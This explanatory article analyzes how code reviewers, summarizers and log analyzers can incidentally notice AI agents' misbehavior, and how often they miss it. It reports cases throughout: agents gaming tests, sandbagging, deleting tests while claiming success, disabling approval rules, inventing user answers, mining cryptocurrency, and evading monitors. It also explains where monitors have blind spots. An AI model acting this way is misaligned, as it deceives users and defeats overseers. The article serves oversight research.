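# Incidental AI tools as channels for noticing misbehavior by other AI systems

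## AI agents, the records they leave and the tools that read them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code repository. Unlike a chatbot, which answers in text, an agent edits files, runs programs and changes live systems, often for long stretches with nobody watching. Other AI tools, such as code reviewers, summarizers and log analyzers, read much of what agents produce. Companies deploy these tools to find bugs, shorten text or sort security alerts, not to supervise agents, but they sometimes reveal that an agent did something its user or developer did not want. A tool is an incidental channel for noticing misbehavior when its ordinary output can reveal this to someone able to act. How reliable such channels are depends first on what an agent leaves behind for a tool to read.

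### From instruction to merged change

Coding is the best-documented kind of agent work. A typical coding agent is Copilot, from GitHub, the largest host of software projects. Suppose a developer asks Copilot to fix a fault in a login page. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025), the agent opens a draft pull request, makes its changes in the background and then asks the developer for a review. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project's shared code, with a description and room for comments. Copilot works in its own temporary computing environment, where GitHub says it can run automated tests and linters (programs that check code for simple errors) before it uploads anything. The developer may comment and ask for corrections, which starts a new session. When the change looks right, someone merges it.

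Even a small task like this leaves several records. The fullest is the transcript, the record of one agent run. It typically contains the instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and their output, according to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The institute, a British government body that tests AI models, ran agents based on nine models through 71 hacking exercises and collected 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel. That is too much for people to read by hand, which is one reason they use AI tools to read transcripts.

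A transcript may not include the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, gathered almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging, and a little over 6,600 of the sessions contained reasoning. Recorded reasoning can also be very short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied an earlier release of the same collection, in which the median reasoning entry was 40 characters long. They took this as a sign that the logs held summaries of the reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

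The code change is a much smaller record. It shows which lines the agent added and removed, along with the agent's description of the change, but leaves out most of the work. In the SWE-chat sessions, shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) make up more than 45% of the tool calls, and only about 59% of the code that agents produced survived into what users committed, or saved to the project's history. GitHub has narrowed this gap for its own agent, Copilot. *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that each Copilot commit names the person who assigned the task as co-author, and that since March 2026 its message has also included a permanent link to the session logs, which the reviewer still has to open.

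Test results record which automated checks passed and which failed. An agent with permission to edit the tests can change what counts as a pass, even though the results look like the most objective of the records it leaves.

Finally, the surrounding machines keep logs, which record the agent's actions independently of its own account. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk, lists cloud logs, billing records, network monitoring and shell histories among the things a misbehaving agent would have to make consistent with its story. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that recent incidents left a good deal of evidence in reasoning traces, logs and other telemetry, but that such evidence helps only as long as the agent cannot subvert the systems that record it.

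Many developers instead start with the agent's closing message, which reports what it did. Across 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that this self-report referred to about one action in eleven. When they gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the kinds of action taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. The reports were no fuller in sessions where a human later had to correct the agent. The one-in-eleven figure makes reports look worse than they are, because the method credits each statement with at most one action. "I ran the tests" counts once even if the agent ran them ten times, and no developer wants a list of every file the agent opened. Leaving things out is also not the same as lying. Still, a person or tool that reads only the self-report has only the agent's selection of events and no way to check it.

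### The tools and their jobs

Different AI tools read different records, and their jobs shape what they look for.

| Record | What it holds | AI tool that commonly reads it | The tool's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Instruction, tool calls and results, sometimes reasoning | Summarizer or transcript analysis tool | Shorten the run, or explain why it failed |
| Code change and description | Lines added and removed, commit messages | Code reviewer | Find bugs and suggest fixes |
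| Test results | Checks passed and failed | Code reviewer or build assistant | Explain failures |
| System and network logs | Commands, logins, connections, cloud usage | Log analyzer | Group and rank alerts |

Among the tools with usage figures, AI code reviewers are the most widespread. GitHub's reviewer finds bugs and potential performance problems and suggests fixes, according to *Copilot code review now generally available* (GitHub, 2025). By March 2026 it accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site (GitHub, *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*). At first it could not automatically review pull requests opened by bots, because there was no licensed account to bill. In August, GitHub lifted this restriction for organizations that enable the relevant policy (GitHub, 2026). In those organizations, an AI reviewer can now read a coding agent's work before any person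 does.

A summarizer condenses a long session, a discussion or a set of changes into a few paragraphs. It is meant to keep what matters to the reader, so it may leave out an odd command deep in the record. Transcript analysis tools also sort and count. The AI Security Institute analyzed transcripts to learn why its agents failed at tasks, and found one agent that refused 10% of its attempts and several that often declared hard tasks unsolvable. Although this was a study of capability, the institute also notes that agents with similar pass rates can differ in how readily they take disruptive actions or misreport progress. An analyst looking for failures may come across either behavior.

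Security and operations staff use log analyzers to process alerts and records from servers and networks. The analyzers merge duplicates, rank the rest by urgency and suggest an explanation. Log entries may not show whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent caused them, so an analyzer can flag an agent's actions as an ordinary intrusion.

### What counts as misbehavior

Misbehavior here means any action by an agent that clearly goes against what its user or developer intended, whether or not the agent hides it. Disabling a test because it would expose a bug counts as misbehavior, but introducing the bug by mistake does not.

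The best public collection of cases is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. As of June 2026, it held 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each incident on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and on deception, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier the agent stays within the task's bounds, and in the highest it resists an active human investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's own published account of that model. Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps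 that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

Many of the cases are reward hacking, or getting a high score by a route the task setter did not intend. 80,000 Hours recounts several examples in its discussion of METR's research. An agent that was supposed to speed up a program tampered with the test and disabled the timer. Another had to recreate a program from scratch and tried to run the original secretly in the background. A third got hold of the answer key and made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might give it away. A fourth found that the account it was told to use had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only outputs, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. A fifth built an exploit that deleted itself afterwards in case anyone inspected the files.

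The self-deleting exploit is compatible with METR's finding that no agent in the catalogue took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs, because deleting a file leaves the deletion command in the transcript. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. That is encouraging, but the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody caught, so an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in it.

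For the same reason, nobody can use the catalogue to estimate how common misbehavior is. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, picking the most interesting from a quick review in which it had found more than 100 cheating solutions. Another 24 came from an AI agent's search of public documents. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards (the reports a developer publishes about a new model) and three were in an OpenAI blog post. Companies that took part in METR's assessment shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes. METR also left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and it says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Above all, nobody counted the runs in which these agents behaved well, so the incidents can't be converted into a rate.

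The count of 44 is also out of date and is plainly no guide to the total. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that figure after the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). More cases have come out since. Meta disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access and that the model then exploited a vulnerability at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Parekh's *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026) cites a September report by the news outlet Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Those episodes are not yet confirmed cases.

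*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer pushed back, and found 16,118 episodes. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of them, misreported its own work in 23% and gone beyond the scope of the request in 10% (an episode could carry more than one label). Many of the rest were misunderstandings or faulty code, which are failures but not misbehavior in the sense used here. About nine in ten episodes took up the developer's effort and reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. The study includes only problems that a developer noticed and objected to in the chat, so it misses cases where an agent successfully deceived its user, which are the ones where a second reader would be most valuable.

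### Purpose-built monitors and trusted monitoring

A purpose-built monitor is a system that a company deploys to detect misbehavior by AI agents. It is usually a language model that reads transcripts. It differs from a code reviewer or a summarizer in that someone has written instructions about what misbehavior to look for, chosen how suspicious a run must be to raise an alert, and assigned people to look at the alerts.

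One such arrangement, trusted monitoring, comes from AI control, a line of research on safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to defeat them. A model judged unlikely to deceive, usually a weaker one, watches the work of a capable model that its developer does not fully trust. The monitor is trusted to be honest, not necessarily to be skilled, and a weaker model may not understand what a stronger one is doing. In untrusted monitoring, the monitor is a model that might itself deceive, perhaps a copy of the one it watches. According to 80,000 Hours, the usual check is for the developer to plant made-up examples of misbehavior and see whether the monitor flags them.

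### Recall, precision and base rates

Four quantities describe how well any of these tools detects misbehavior. In the following example, an agent misbehaved in 4 of 100 sessions, and a tool flagged 15 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| No misbehavior | 12 | 84 | 96 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of sessions with misbehavior, here 4%. Recall is the share of those sessions that the tool flags, 3 out of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of sessions without misbehavior that it flags, 12 out of 96, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 3 out of 15, or 20%, so a person who follows up every flag will find nothing wrong four times out of five.

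Precision depends heavily on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If agents misbehave in 20 sessions out of 100, the same tool, with the same recall and false-positive rate, flags 15 real cases and 10 innocent sessions, so precision rises to 60%. If they misbehave in one session out of 1,000, precision falls to about 0.6%, or one real case in roughly 170 flags, and few people would keep reading the alerts for long.

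For this reason, a monitor that covers a whole company has to flag very little. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran one over tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of those conversations were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. At the false-positive rate in the example, ten million runs with no misbehavior would have produced 1.25 million false alarms.

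Recall is harder to measure than precision because it depends on the cases the tool missed, and in real use nobody has a list of those. Researchers can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flags. To estimate recall, they plant known cases or search the same sessions with a second method, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that those cases resemble the ones that matter.

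## What makes a channel incidental

A code reviewer and a purpose-built monitor can run on the same model and read the same pull request. They differ in the job they were assigned, what they are instructed to look for, and who receives their output.

An incidental channel is an AI tool instructed to do a job other than detecting misbehavior by AI agents, such as finding bugs, writing a short summary or ranking alerts. Its output goes to someone who wanted that job done but could also reject the agent's change, stop the agent or tell somebody with the authority to do so. A purpose-built monitor instead sends its alerts to a reviewer who expects to judge whether an agent did something wrong.

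The recipient is part of the definition because noticing misbehavior has no effect if nobody learns of it. If a summary mentions that an agent deleted a log but goes into a folder that nobody opens, there is no channel.

A model's instructions can change what it detects in the same record. SWE-bench is a widely used test in which agents repair real software faults. Some agents cheated on it by running git log, a command that lists a project's past changes, and copying the official fix from the history. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, which they were using as a judge. The model rated it as not suspicious and called it "a routine investigation step". It recognized the problem only after the researchers gave it the report describing the exploit. This is a single example, and developers look through a project's history for innocent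 reasons every day. But the judge was rating how suspicious the action was, and a code reviewer with instructions to find bugs has even less reason to object.

### One model, two jobs

Whether a channel is incidental depends on what the model is deployed to do, so the same model can be an incidental channel in one job and a dedicated monitor in another. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles. The model reviewed proposed code changes for common errors, obvious security vulnerabilities and mismatches between a change's intended and actual behavior. It also powered a supervisor for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that was meant to catch misaligned actions, meaning actions in pursuit of aims the developer did not intend.

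For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor ran on at least a tenth of code edits and shell commands, and each time it examined the session's earlier actions as well as the latest one. It produced about 10,000 positives a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then filtered out common false alarms, and a summarizer running on the same model condensed the remaining transcripts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

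That summarizer was part of a purpose-built monitor. If Sonnet 4.5 summarized the same transcripts for a developer who wanted a progress update, it would be an incidental channel. So a model's score as a monitor is poor evidence of what it would reveal as a summarizer or code reviewer.

The balance between dedicated monitors and incidental tools also shifts over time. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended offline monitoring, in which a monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted, to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. A code reviewer or summarizer is a second reader in sessions that a monitor already reads, but it may be the only reader in others.

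### Cases near the border

Security tools come close to being purpose-built for noticing misbehavior by AI systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that used language models to sort security alerts and revealed an intrusion by AI agents. It was an incidental channel because the company ran it to find intruders in general, not to supervise agents. But unlike a summarizer, it was already meant to detect hostile acts, and only the kind of intruder was new.

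A tool is still incidental when a company knowingly relies on it to limit misbehavior by AI systems. Anthropic, for example, writes that its security monitoring aims at outside attackers and malicious insiders but "may limit misaligned model actions internally as well". A tool becomes purpose-built when someone adapts it for AI agents by rewriting its instructions, resetting its alert thresholds or assigning reviewers.

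Something similar happened at Alibaba, where the detector was a firewall. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model for agent work. The firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside break-in. When the violations recurred, they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted processors to mining and, in one case, opened a connection that gave an outside machine a way in, though neither action was part of any task.

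The firewall falls outside the definition because the paper does not describe it as an AI tool, though an AI log analyzer that read the same alerts would qualify. The alerts were accurate and severe, but they identified a server, and the team had to work out that an agent was responsible.

Transcript analysis is harder to classify, because one search can ask about many things. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language-model tool called Docent to search some of the logs. They wanted to know whether the scores reflected real ability. They found eight cases in which an agent had located a benchmark's answers online, and others in which an agent booked flights with the wrong credit card. This looks like incidental discovery in the course of quality control. However, the search criteria included "shortcuts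 or gaming", and the team also wanted to find actions that would be catastrophic in real use. For those behaviors Docent was working as a monitor. Only misbehavior that the criteria left out would count as an incidental find. (The wrong credit card may have been a plain mistake, in which case it was not misbehavior at all.)

Sometimes people learn what an agent did because something breaks. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report about a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Under either account, the outage is not a channel in the sense used here, because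 it is harm rather than a tool's output. If harm counted as detection, every visible disaster would be a success for oversight. An AI tool that reads the logs and reports the cause of the outage to engineers could be an incidental channel, although it would identify the problem only after the harm had occurred.

One agent may also notice what another has done. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and a shared chat server, and invited twenty researchers to interact with them for two weeks. One researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After their owner reminded both agents to check their email, each posted a summary of its recent activity in a shared channel. Although nobody had asked Doug to assess Mira, Doug then warned Mira there that the researcher was trying the same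 trick on both of them.

This was an incidental channel because Doug was working as a general assistant and the owner could read the exchange. A private exchange between the two agents would not have qualified. The case is weak evidence about misbehavior, though, since Mira had been too trusting rather than clearly defying its owner. The remedy also may not have lasted, because Mira announced that it would refuse such requests in future, but the researchers could not find the new policy in its memory files.

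The last case is a code reviewer with one extra line in its instructions, asking it to report suspicious changes. Anthropic's reviewer had something like this line, a check for mismatches between a change's stated purpose and its effects, and the company calls the arrangement "automatic pull-request monitoring". The line makes the reviewer a monitor only in what it looks for. It does not supply an alert threshold or a person to handle alerts, so the comment still goes to a developer who expects a list of bugs. Such a reviewer is best treated as a mixed case. Its results should not be credited to reviewers that lack the line because, as the git log example shows, telling a model what to look for can determine whether it recognizes a problem.

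### The argument for counting on them

Anthropic's report contains an informal version of the argument, applied to people. Among its safeguards, the company lists employees who routinely report surprising behavior by its models, and outside users whose complaints arrive by email, feedback buttons and social media. With so many people looking, somebody is likely to notice serious misbehavior. The same reasoning is tempting for AI tools, which now read a large share of what agents produce. It rests on five premises:

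1. Some tool reads the evidence.
2. The tool recognizes the misbehavior.
3. The tool's output mentions it.
4. The message reaches someone who acts.
5. The tools do not all fail together.

The first four conditions all have to hold for the same tool. If a code reviewer recognizes a problem but leaves it out of its review, an attentive reader of a summarizer's output does not help.

Evidence of misbehavior often exists, but something has to read it. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents in its catalogue "if applied". *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports four incidents in which agents gamed their scores. In two of them, the agents' own reports had stated the exploit before the operator found it in the scores. One group of agents had listed a loophole under "review risk" in its final message, and another agent had written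 in its notebook that it intended to exploit a gap in the rules. A summarizer that read those reports would have needed to infer very little. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they support the paper's remark that "Reading the notebooks is a cheap detector".

The blogger thezvi, a critic of Anthropic, gives a larger example in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Thezvi paraphrases the company's August 2026 report as arguing that Anthropic would notice serious misbehavior by its models because it monitors its logs. Thezvi replies that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that three of the incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

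An incidental tool with a different job from a monitor's, such as a code reviewer, might notice misbehavior that the monitor's designers never thought of. A monitor's instructions usually list known kinds of misbehavior, and Zhong and colleagues argue that new kinds may fall outside any such list.

But their own system for finding new kinds of misbehavior, Hodoscope, relies on comparing runs, which most incidental tools cannot do. It groups similar actions from many runs and highlights those that one model takes unusually often. On a coding benchmark called Commit0, it showed that MiniMax-M2.5 was searching the project history far more than other models. The researchers then found that the model was copying the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. A summarizer that processes one session at a time gets only a few ordinary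 commands and has no other runs to compare them with.

**Mention.** A tool can process the evidence, and even identify it as strange in its chain of thought, but leave it out of the output. The user may have asked for three paragraphs, or for bugs in order of severity, and an agent's odd conduct may not fit either request. Someone who reads only the output can't distinguish this omission from a failure to recognize the evidence. Researchers can distinguish them by reading the tool's reasoning, where it is available, or by asking the tool a direct question afterwards. The distinction matters because an instruction about what to report can fix an omission more easily than a failure to recognize the evidence.

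Even if the tool's output mentions the problem, it may reach the wrong person or no person at all. If a coding agent handles its own review comments, for example, the warning goes to the agent that caused the problem.

People also filter messages, so a finding can appear in a draft without reaching the people who make decisions. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on an internal document for a meeting about outages in Amazon's retail business. An early version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon responded that only one incident had involved AI tools and that AI-written code had caused none of them, so the deletion may have corrected an error.

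Even the right reader may not act. At Anthropic, people usually had to approve any shell command from a coding agent that was not on their allowlist. The company judged this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious, so people stop being careful. A developer who reads dozens of routine comments from a code reviewer is in much the same position.

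A second tool adds protection only if it is independent enough to succeed where the first one fails. Two tools may run on the same model, read the same incomplete record or send their comments to the same busy developer. Agreement between them can then be misleading. In Shapira and colleagues' study, for example, two agents confirmed each other's conclusion by relying on the same chat account, which may have been compromised.

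Purpose-built monitors depend on a similar chain. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asks companies to report what fraction of their models' output they monitor, what fraction of planted attacks reaches a human reviewer, what fraction of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitor flags planted attacks but not how often those attacks remain flagged after the later filters. A company that deploys an AI code reviewer to find bugs has much less reason to measure any of these stages, because it would have to plant misbehavior and track it through to a person's decision.

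### A worked example

The table uses invented numbers to show how quickly the losses add up. Each stage's chance of success assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Delivery and action are separate stages here, although they share a premise above.

| Stage | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reads the evidence | 0.5 | 50% |
| It recognizes the misbehavior | 0.4 | 20% |
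| Its output mentions it | 0.5 | 10% |
| The message reaches someone able to act | 0.6 | 6% |
| That person acts | 0.5 | 3% |

Although most of the five stages succeed at least half the time, a single tool leads to action in only 3% of cases. A model with perfect recognition would raise that figure only to 7.5%, because most cases would still fail at one of the other four stages.

Now suppose that twenty such tools have a chance to read evidence of the same incident, and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail is 0.97 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 54%. The chance that at least one leads to action is therefore:

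1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.46, or about 46%

Many poor detectors can add up to a fair one, which is the strength of the argument for incidental tools. One tool with twenty independent chances to catch the same agent also has a 46% chance of leading to action at least once, so habitual misbehavior is easier to catch than a single act. At Alibaba, the team went back to the training records because the violations kept recurring.

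The 46% figure assumes that the tools succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all twenty tools send their comments to one developer, so that delivery and action succeed or fail for all the tools at once. The chance that both succeed is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Each tool still has a separate 10% chance of producing a comment about the misbehavior, so the chance that at least one does is about 88%. The overall chance is then 88% × 30%, or about 26%. The next table shows the same calculation for other shared stages.

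| Stages that succeed or fail for all twenty tools together | Chance that at least one leads to action |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Recognition | 32% |
| Delivery and action | 26% |
| Recognition, delivery and action | 12% |
| All five | 3% |

Shared stages also limit the result. If the tools share recognition, delivery and action, it cannot exceed 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 12%, even with a thousand tools. At that limit, a second developer who reads the comments, or one tool that recognizes different things, helps more than any number of additional copies.

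The example is also too favorable to the tools because it keeps each chance fixed regardless of how many tools there are. In practice, twenty tools also produce roughly twenty times as many false alarms as one. If the developer starts skimming warnings as a result, the developer becomes less likely to act on any of them, including a correct one.

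## What AI code reviewers catch and miss

Benchmarks measure how many ordinary bugs AI code reviewers find, but not how often they notice misbehavior by other AI systems. Any estimate of how often they do has to start from how a reviewer works and what signs of misbehavior can appear in a code change.

### From code change to comment

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) explains how one reviewer works inside a large internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare uses GitLab, a competitor of GitHub that calls a pull request a merge request. When an engineer opens one, the system proceeds as follows:

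1. It removes files that are rarely worth reviewing, such as copies of outside libraries, lists of exact library versions and most machine-generated code.
2. It decides how many AI reviewers to run. A change of up to ten lines normally gets one general reviewer. A change of more than 100 lines, or any change to security-related files, gets up to seven specialists in areas such as security, performance and documentation.
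3. Each specialist reads the parts of the change that concern it, along with the author's description and earlier comments. It can also search the rest of the project. Its instructions list what to flag and what to ignore.
4. A coordinating model collects the findings, merges duplicates and drops any that it judges speculative, trivial or wrong.
5. The system posts a single comment on the merge request. It still approves a change with one warning, but it blocks a change with a critical finding unless a person overrides it.

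Evidence of misbehavior can be lost at any of these steps. The security specialist, for example, should flag passwords and keys in the code but ignore theoretical risks and problems in code that the author did not change. Cloudflare says that without such limits, developers get so many warnings that they quickly learn to ignore them. Over 30 days the system completed 131,246 reviews and averaged about 1.2 findings per review, which is deliberately low. Engineers overrode it on only 0.6% of merge requests. These figures don't measure what the system missed, and none of the specialists is assigned to check whether an agent did something its user would object to.

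Other reviewers read similar material. According to Microsoft (2026), Claude Code's review tool for GitHub reads the change, its title, its description and the comments before it posts feedback. Neither company's list includes the agent's transcript.

### What shows in the change

A code reviewer can notice only misbehavior that leaves some trace in this material.

| Misbehavior | Trace in the code change | Where the rest of the evidence is |
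|---|---|---|
| Deleting or weakening a test | The removed or altered lines | Transcript, for the reason |
| Disabling a check through a project file | The new setting | Transcript, for whether the user agreed |
| Adding a password or key | The password or key | Usually not needed |
| Claiming to have run tests | Only the claim | Transcript or test logs |
| Merging without the required review | None | Transcript or the hosting site's records |
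| Sending data elsewhere during the run | Usually none | Transcript or network logs |

Some misbehavior in real sessions is visible in the code change, and some isn't. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for Transluce, which makes the Docent tool, describes an agent asked to update a set of tests. The agent deleted one that it had failed to convert, then announced "Integration Tests Converted". A reviewer that compared the deleted lines with that claim could have caught the agent. In another session that Transluce examined, an agent switched off type checking, a basic automatic test for errors, by adding a line to TypeScript files in two directories. That line is also plainly visible in the change.

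By contrast, one agent could not merge its work until somebody had approved it. The agent switched off the approval rule and merged the code, which then deployed automatically. It then switched the rule back on. The code was the same as it would have been with an approval, so an AI reviewer could have read every line and correctly found nothing wrong.

Sometimes evidence of misbehavior is visible in a code change but looks innocent. In one case, an agent asked its user sixteen questions through a broken tool, and every answer came back empty. The agent invented the answers, wrote them into a planning file as the user's decisions, and committed the file. The invented answers look like ordinary project notes, and only the transcript shows that the user never answered.

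OpenAI has a separate tool that reviews agents' actions during a run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies actions that would take a coding agent outside its restricted environment. This tool was built for that purpose and overlaps little with code review.

### Evasion and false claims in real sessions

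Transluce also measured how often agents do such things in about 8,600 sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and some from its own staff's work. It looked for monitor evasion, which means weakening a check or review without the user's permission, and overselling, which means making work look more complete or better tested than it is. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a rubric. To reduce false alarms, Transluce had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against the cases marked severe, and revised the rubric after reviewing the disagreements.

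| Sessions | Monitor evasion, all cases | Monitor evasion, severe | Overselling, all cases | Overselling, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 14.7% | 1.9% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

A case counted as severe if the conduct was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. Transluce's own sessions contained almost no severe cases, so the figure of around 2% for each behavior is not a general rate for coding agents. Even within SWE-chat, one user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion. That user's projects had explicit review rules, so the agents had more rules to break. Transluce also notes that some users may have been content to skip the usual process, as when an agent kept overriding merge restrictions and its user kept giving it more work.

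In some of the severe cases, the agent falsely claimed that a review agent had approved its work. In others, the agent declared a change ready to merge without starting the AI reviewers that the project required. A developer who relied on the agent's word would have believed that a second AI system had checked the code. Developers can easily check by looking for the reviewer's own comment on the pull request, but they may not do so when in a hurry.

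Transluce found that such omissions were harder to detect than active misbehavior, because the judge had to read the whole transcript to confirm that something never happened. Transluce found all its cases with purpose-built judges, so the study gives an idea of what misbehavior there is to find, but not of how much an ordinary code reviewer would report.

### How many faults reviewers find

On recent benchmarks, AI code reviewers find well under half of the known faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had nine AI systems review the pull requests that had introduced 174 faults, since fixed by developers, in open-source Python projects. The best two systems, which ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini and revised their own drafts, each found about a third of the faults and nearly half of the most serious ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1%, although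 AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judges a reviewer by the quality of its comments could therefore badly overestimate how much it catches.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned human reviewers' comments into automated tests, let a coding agent revise the code in response to an AI review, and checked whether the revised code passed. Four tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together solved about 40% of the cases. This method somewhat understates what the tools notice. In one case, Claude Code pointed out the same restrictive length limit as the human reviewer but failed the test because it suggested a higher limit instead of a field with no limit.

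Neither benchmark provides much information about false alarms on code that needs no changes. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,000 manually checked pull requests, half of which needed no substantive change. With GPT-5, a review tool called PR-Review found 36% of the issues and 65% of those that affected how the software behaved. But only about 15% of its findings matched an issue that human reviewers had raised. Some of the others may have been reasonable points that the humans overlooked. However, the team also examined 100 false alarms that the tool produced with another model, and traced almost half to a misunderstanding of the surrounding code and another 17% to a tendency to treat any large change as risky. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports a similar bias, with models frequently judging that correct code fails its requirements.

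The SWR-Bench results also suggest why a reviewer might miss a sign of misbehavior in a change with many problems. When a pull request had one known issue, PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro found it 38% of the time. When there were five or more, it found only 9% of them. The published precision and recall imply that the tool produced about 1.3 findings per pull request in the first group and only 1.5 in the second. If an agent deletes a test in a change that also contains four ordinary bugs, a review with one or two findings may leave out the deletion.

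A single review also misses problems that the same model can find on another attempt. When Zeng and colleagues merged ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall rose from 14% to 30%. Current reviewers probably do better, since all the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and even those in CR-Bench-v2 are older than the ones Transluce used as judges.

Developers of review tools give up some recall on purpose. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall for its Codex reviewer, because people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want each finding to have a high expected value:

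value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

By this formula, a bug that would crash the product is worth reporting even if the reviewer is unsure. If an agent disables a check that the code would have passed anyway, the software still works, so a warning saves little, which weighs against reporting it. The developer might still want to know, because the agent could do the same when the code is broken. OpenAI lets users adjust this balance through their instructions to the reviewer, but they would have to think of doing so.

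OpenAI's code reviewer leaves comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. The company takes the similar figures as a sign that the reviewer works on AI-written code too, even though the same underlying model writes and reviews it, which could lead to shared errors. In a separate test on known bugs, however, the reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in AI-written code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams might start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

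All these scores are only indirect evidence of how well reviewers catch misbehavior. The benchmarks consist of mistakes and disagreements from ordinary software projects, where programmers were generally not trying to get around a check. Misbehavior could be easier to find than a bug, because a deleted test is visible at a glance, while a subtle logic error may require the reviewer to work out what the program does. It could also be harder to find, because the code may work perfectly and the reviewer's job is to find code that doesn't. A recall of one third for bugs therefore doesn't imply a one-in-three chance of noticing misbehavior.

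### How the author's description sways a review

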